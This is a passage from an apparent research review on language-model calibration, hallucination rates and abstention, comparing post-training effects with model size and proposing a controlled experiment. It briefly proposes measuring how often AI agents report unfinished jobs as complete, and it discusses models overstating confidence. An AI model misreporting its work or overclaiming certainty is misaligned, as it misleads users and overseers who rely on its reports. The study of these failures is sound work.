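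(The paper says that it scored all four options for each question. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.42 is impossibly high for a model with 58% accuracy if the score averages over four options, so the published figures almost certainly cover only the option the model chose.)

Post-training raised the average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22, even though it raised accuracy by about 5 points. Higher accuracy should have reduced an overconfident model's calibration error, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy.

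The researchers also tested whether the chat format caused the 0.16 increase. Post-trained models normally receive a conversation with marked user and assistant turns, while base models receive plain text. When the post-trained models received plain text too, about 0.13 of the increase remained, so most of it came from the model itself.

Size made no obvious difference before post-training. The three smaller base models had an average calibration error of 0.06 and the three larger ones 0.07, so they don't show the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues reported. After post-training, the larger models had much lower error than the smaller ones, 0.16 against 0.28. But within each family, estimated confidence barely differs, while accuracy differs by 10 to 16 points. The larger models had lower error mainly because they got more questions right, not because they were more cautious.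 Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with almost exactly the error it would have had if it had put 100% on every answer it chose.

Errors in stated confidence also varied more with post-training than with model size. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn and asked the model for a percentage. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that always said 100% would have an error of 0.75. The base models averaged 0.39, which is already poor, and the post-trained ones averaged 0.61 in the chat format. The larger post-trained models did only slightly better than the smaller ones, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.63, and Qwen3 30B did slightly worse than Qwen3 4B.

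### Which training steps preserve calibration?

Comparing the first and last versions of a model can't show which training stage harmed its calibration. In earlier work reviewed by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) blamed instruction tuning and synthetic data. This seems at first to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that supervised examples corrected most of a model's miscalibration.

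The two can both be right, because "supervised training" can mean training on very different examples. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of questions they tested. General instruction data may not match the questions a model is later asked, so the model can learn from it to answer firmly regardless of how likely it is to be right.

Other researchers have tried to restore the calibration that post-training removes. Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed a fine-tuning method that accounts for calibration. Luo and colleagues (2025) use the base model's confidence to guide the calibration of its post-trained version, a method that needs no answer key. If the base model's confidence is a good enough reference for this, a developer who keeps the base model can easily measure how much calibration each later stage of training removes.

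Kirichenko and colleagues' stage-by-stage results for Tülu 3 suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the step that harms abstention. Model size can't explain the results because it stayed the same throughout.

### Models trust an answer more when it appears as their own

A model's overconfidence can also change without any change to its training or size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer to a question either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were consistently more confident when the answer appeared to be their own.

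| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Extra confidence in "own" answer, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Choice from seven labels, "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged about 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the options appeared in the user's message, and about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own replies.

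This is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model trust the user's answer more. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In the experiment that was bad evidence, because the researchers had planted every option in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones. They also worded the request for a percentage slightly differently, using "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the 18 points.

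Larger models weren't reliably less prone to the effect. For stated percentages, the gap fell from 8 points to 2 between the smaller and larger Llama models, but it rose from 20 to 35 in Qwen3 and from 12 to 32 in Gemma 3. The experiment can't establish whether post-training causes the effect, because the researchers didn't test base models. Post-training is a plausible cause, since that is when a model learns to act as an assistant.

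An operator who wants to know how sure a model is can present the model's answer as though the user had suggested it. This lowered the average calibration error on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method, without retraining. It could distort a comparison between systems if an evaluator used this framing for only one of them.

### Knowledge grows with size, but caution doesn't

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Jackson and colleagues plotted both against the number of parameters in openly available models and found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall.

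The commercial models at the benchmark's launch in November 2025 fit this pattern. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Elon Musk had said that Grok 4 had three trillion parameters, which may help explain how much it knew. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's less capable models on this test, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. (The launch article gave 28%.)

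Since then, both very small and very capable models have held the record for the lowest hallucination rate.

| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 28% | Grok 4, 39% |
| Earlier in 2026 | Grok 4.20, 17% | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

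The December figures aren't directly comparable with the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. Version 1.1 also switched the grading model to GPT-5.6 Luna.

On the new version, models that know more still don't tend to guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that Astra ranked second in accuracy. Yet the hallucination rates of Astra and Sol were 59% and 55% at maximum effort. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, seems to have a similar rate. It got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. Those 12 points are roughly 57% of the 21 it didn't get right, which gives its hallucination rate.

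The models with the lowest rates in December have little in common. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were both at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, was at 8%. Carbon is among the strongest models on the company's general ranking, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Its net score was outside the top three, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. Either its caution lowered its accuracy or it knew less than Fable 5.2.

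### Can the small models tell what they don't know?

MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, has only about a billion parameters. Its 1% hallucination rate in September could mean that it was very good at recognising gaps in its knowledge, or that it hardly answered anything. We can check this from the published scores, because a model's accuracy minus its index is the share of questions it got wrong. The table shows this calculation for four models on the original version of the test.

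| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right, of those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | 82% | 19% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | At most 1% | About 1% | 1% | At most 40% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-1B declined "the vast majority" of questions and scored −1. Together with its hallucination rate of 1%, that score implies that it gave very few correct answers and more wrong ones. Because the figures are rounded, they don't show whether it chose well which few questions to answer. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining "the more honest posture", which is fair compared with inventing thousands of answers, but abstaining on every question would have earned a higher score of 0.

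A commenter on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also warns that a small model can get a good rate by declining often.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, so about 28% of its attempts were correct. If it had selected those questions at random, it would have got about 28% right by attempting them all. That is hard to believe of a model with 2.6 billion parameters, since Qwen3.5 9B got only 16% right with over three times as many. MiniCPM5-2B was therefore probably better than chance at selecting questions it could answer. This ability was weak, since seven in ten of its attempts still failed, and its score of −12 was also lower than it would have got by answering nothing.

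These small models are good evidence that a model doesn't have to be large to have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, an earlier OpenBMB model of similar size, scored −85, which means it got at least 85% of the questions wrong. OpenBMB evidently changed something other than size, though it hasn't been established that the change was a reward for abstaining. The earlier model also differed in that it handled images.

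### Guessing can change while knowledge stays the same

Google's models improved in knowledge and caution at different times. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had much more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but the same hallucination rate, 88%. The rate fell by 38 points with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis shows almost identical accuracy for these two models, 56% and 55%. Wrong answers fell from about 39% to about 22% of all questions, with almost no loss of correct ones.

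Accuracy stayed the same, so greater knowledge can't explain that drop, and a change in size is unlikely to. Post-training is a more likely cause, but this is unconfirmed because, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, Google hasn't disclosed even Gemini 3 Pro's parameter count or training methods.

xAI's models moved in the same direction, from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20 on Artificial Analysis' later leaderboard. There is also a hint from two models of different sizes. The September leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues' benchmark lists G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. If the names mean what such names usually do, these are a 3-billion and a 39-billion-parameter model from one family, with nearly the same rate.

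Better models don't necessarily give more complete answers. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the general ranking but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to the model leaving out key facts more often.

### Where "training, not scale" goes wrong

Most of this evidence fits the view that a model's tendency to guess depends on its training, not its size. AbstentionBench found that increasing model size did little to improve abstention, and OverclaimBench found no clear effect of capability on overclaiming. Size does, however, affect how many false answers people get.

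Training a small model to guess less often can bring its errors below those of a larger model, but it can't supply the knowledge the small model lacks. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and a large one knows 600. If both guess wrongly on half of the questions they can't answer, they have the same hallucination rate, but the small model gives 450 wrong answers and the large one gives 200. Training the small model to guess wrongly on only a fifth of the questions it can't answer would reduce its wrong answers to 180, but it would still give only 100 right answers.

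Size also changes the set of questions on which a model must either guess or abstain. A small model may recognize nothing in a question about an obscure Estonian law, which makes it easy to abstain. A large model may know what the law covers and who proposed it, but be unsure of the year. Fable 5.2 probably has this kind of partial knowledge about many of the questions it can't answer. Its hallucination rate could therefore be higher than a small model's even if it were equally cautious about any given question. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them get wrong would correct for this.

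Larger models may also have better signals to act on. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a model leans towards answering a question. In most model families, this measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger models. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model leaned towards an answer ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. This is some evidence that size helps, although all ten models had been through post-training, and the models with the lowest and highest shares come from different developers.

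Training and scale are not fully separate, because developers usually train larger models on different amounts of text, and sometimes on different text. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on a base model's errors that depends on how often facts appear in the training data and has no term for the number of parameters. A larger model can memorise more of its training text, but it can't memorise a person's birthday if the text doesn't include it.

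Models from different developers differ in even more ways. The companies behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon use different data, rewards and instructions, and the published rates are for different effort settings, maximum for Astra and medium for Carbon. The gap between 59% and 4% is far too large to be noise, and it is useful to a customer comparing the two products, but it provides very little evidence about whether training or size caused it.

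### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers would need to vary size and reward independently to settle the question. They could pretrain models with, say, 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same text, then post-train separate copies of each with three different rewards: one for correctness only, one that also penalises wrong answers, and one that adds a calibration score. Running each combination three times would take 27 post-training runs.

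Let $y_{s,r}$ be the share of unknown questions on which a model of size $s$, trained with reward $r$, gives a wrong answer. The results could then be split into

$$y_{s,r} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_r + \gamma_{s,r},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ the effect of size, $\beta_r$ the effect of the reward, and $\gamma_{s,r}$ whatever depends on the particular combination. "Training, not scale" predicts large differences in $\beta$ and small ones in $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. If a penalty cut guessing from 80% to 30% at every size, the claim would hold. If it did so in the smallest model but only cut guessing from 80% to 70% in the largest, the effect of training would itself depend on size.

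Everything else should stay the same, including the supervised examples, prompts, chat format, amount of reasoning and number of training steps. The small models shouldn't be trained on the large models' outputs, since they could pick up the large models' habits along with their knowledge. All the models should also get a common set of test questions that none of them can answer even when told to guess, so that the large models don't get harder unanswerable questions than the small ones.

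A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, so a small model and a large one would learn different amounts from the same questions. This problem can't be fully solved, but the researchers could run the experiment once with identical questions and once with questions chosen so that each model starts with about half of them right. If the results agreed, question difficulty probably wouldn't be causing them.

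An agent version would replace the three rewards with graders. One grader would see only the final report, and another would also see the log of opened files. Each size of model would need some jobs it can finish and some it can't, because a model that finishes every job has no unfinished work to report as complete. The outcome would be the share of unfinished jobs that the agent reports as complete.

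Pretraining three models from scratch is expensive, but a developer that already has base models of several sizes trained on the same text would only have to repeat the post-training. Even a smaller experiment, with two sizes and two rewards, would give better evidence of what causes the differences than another leaderboard of finished products.
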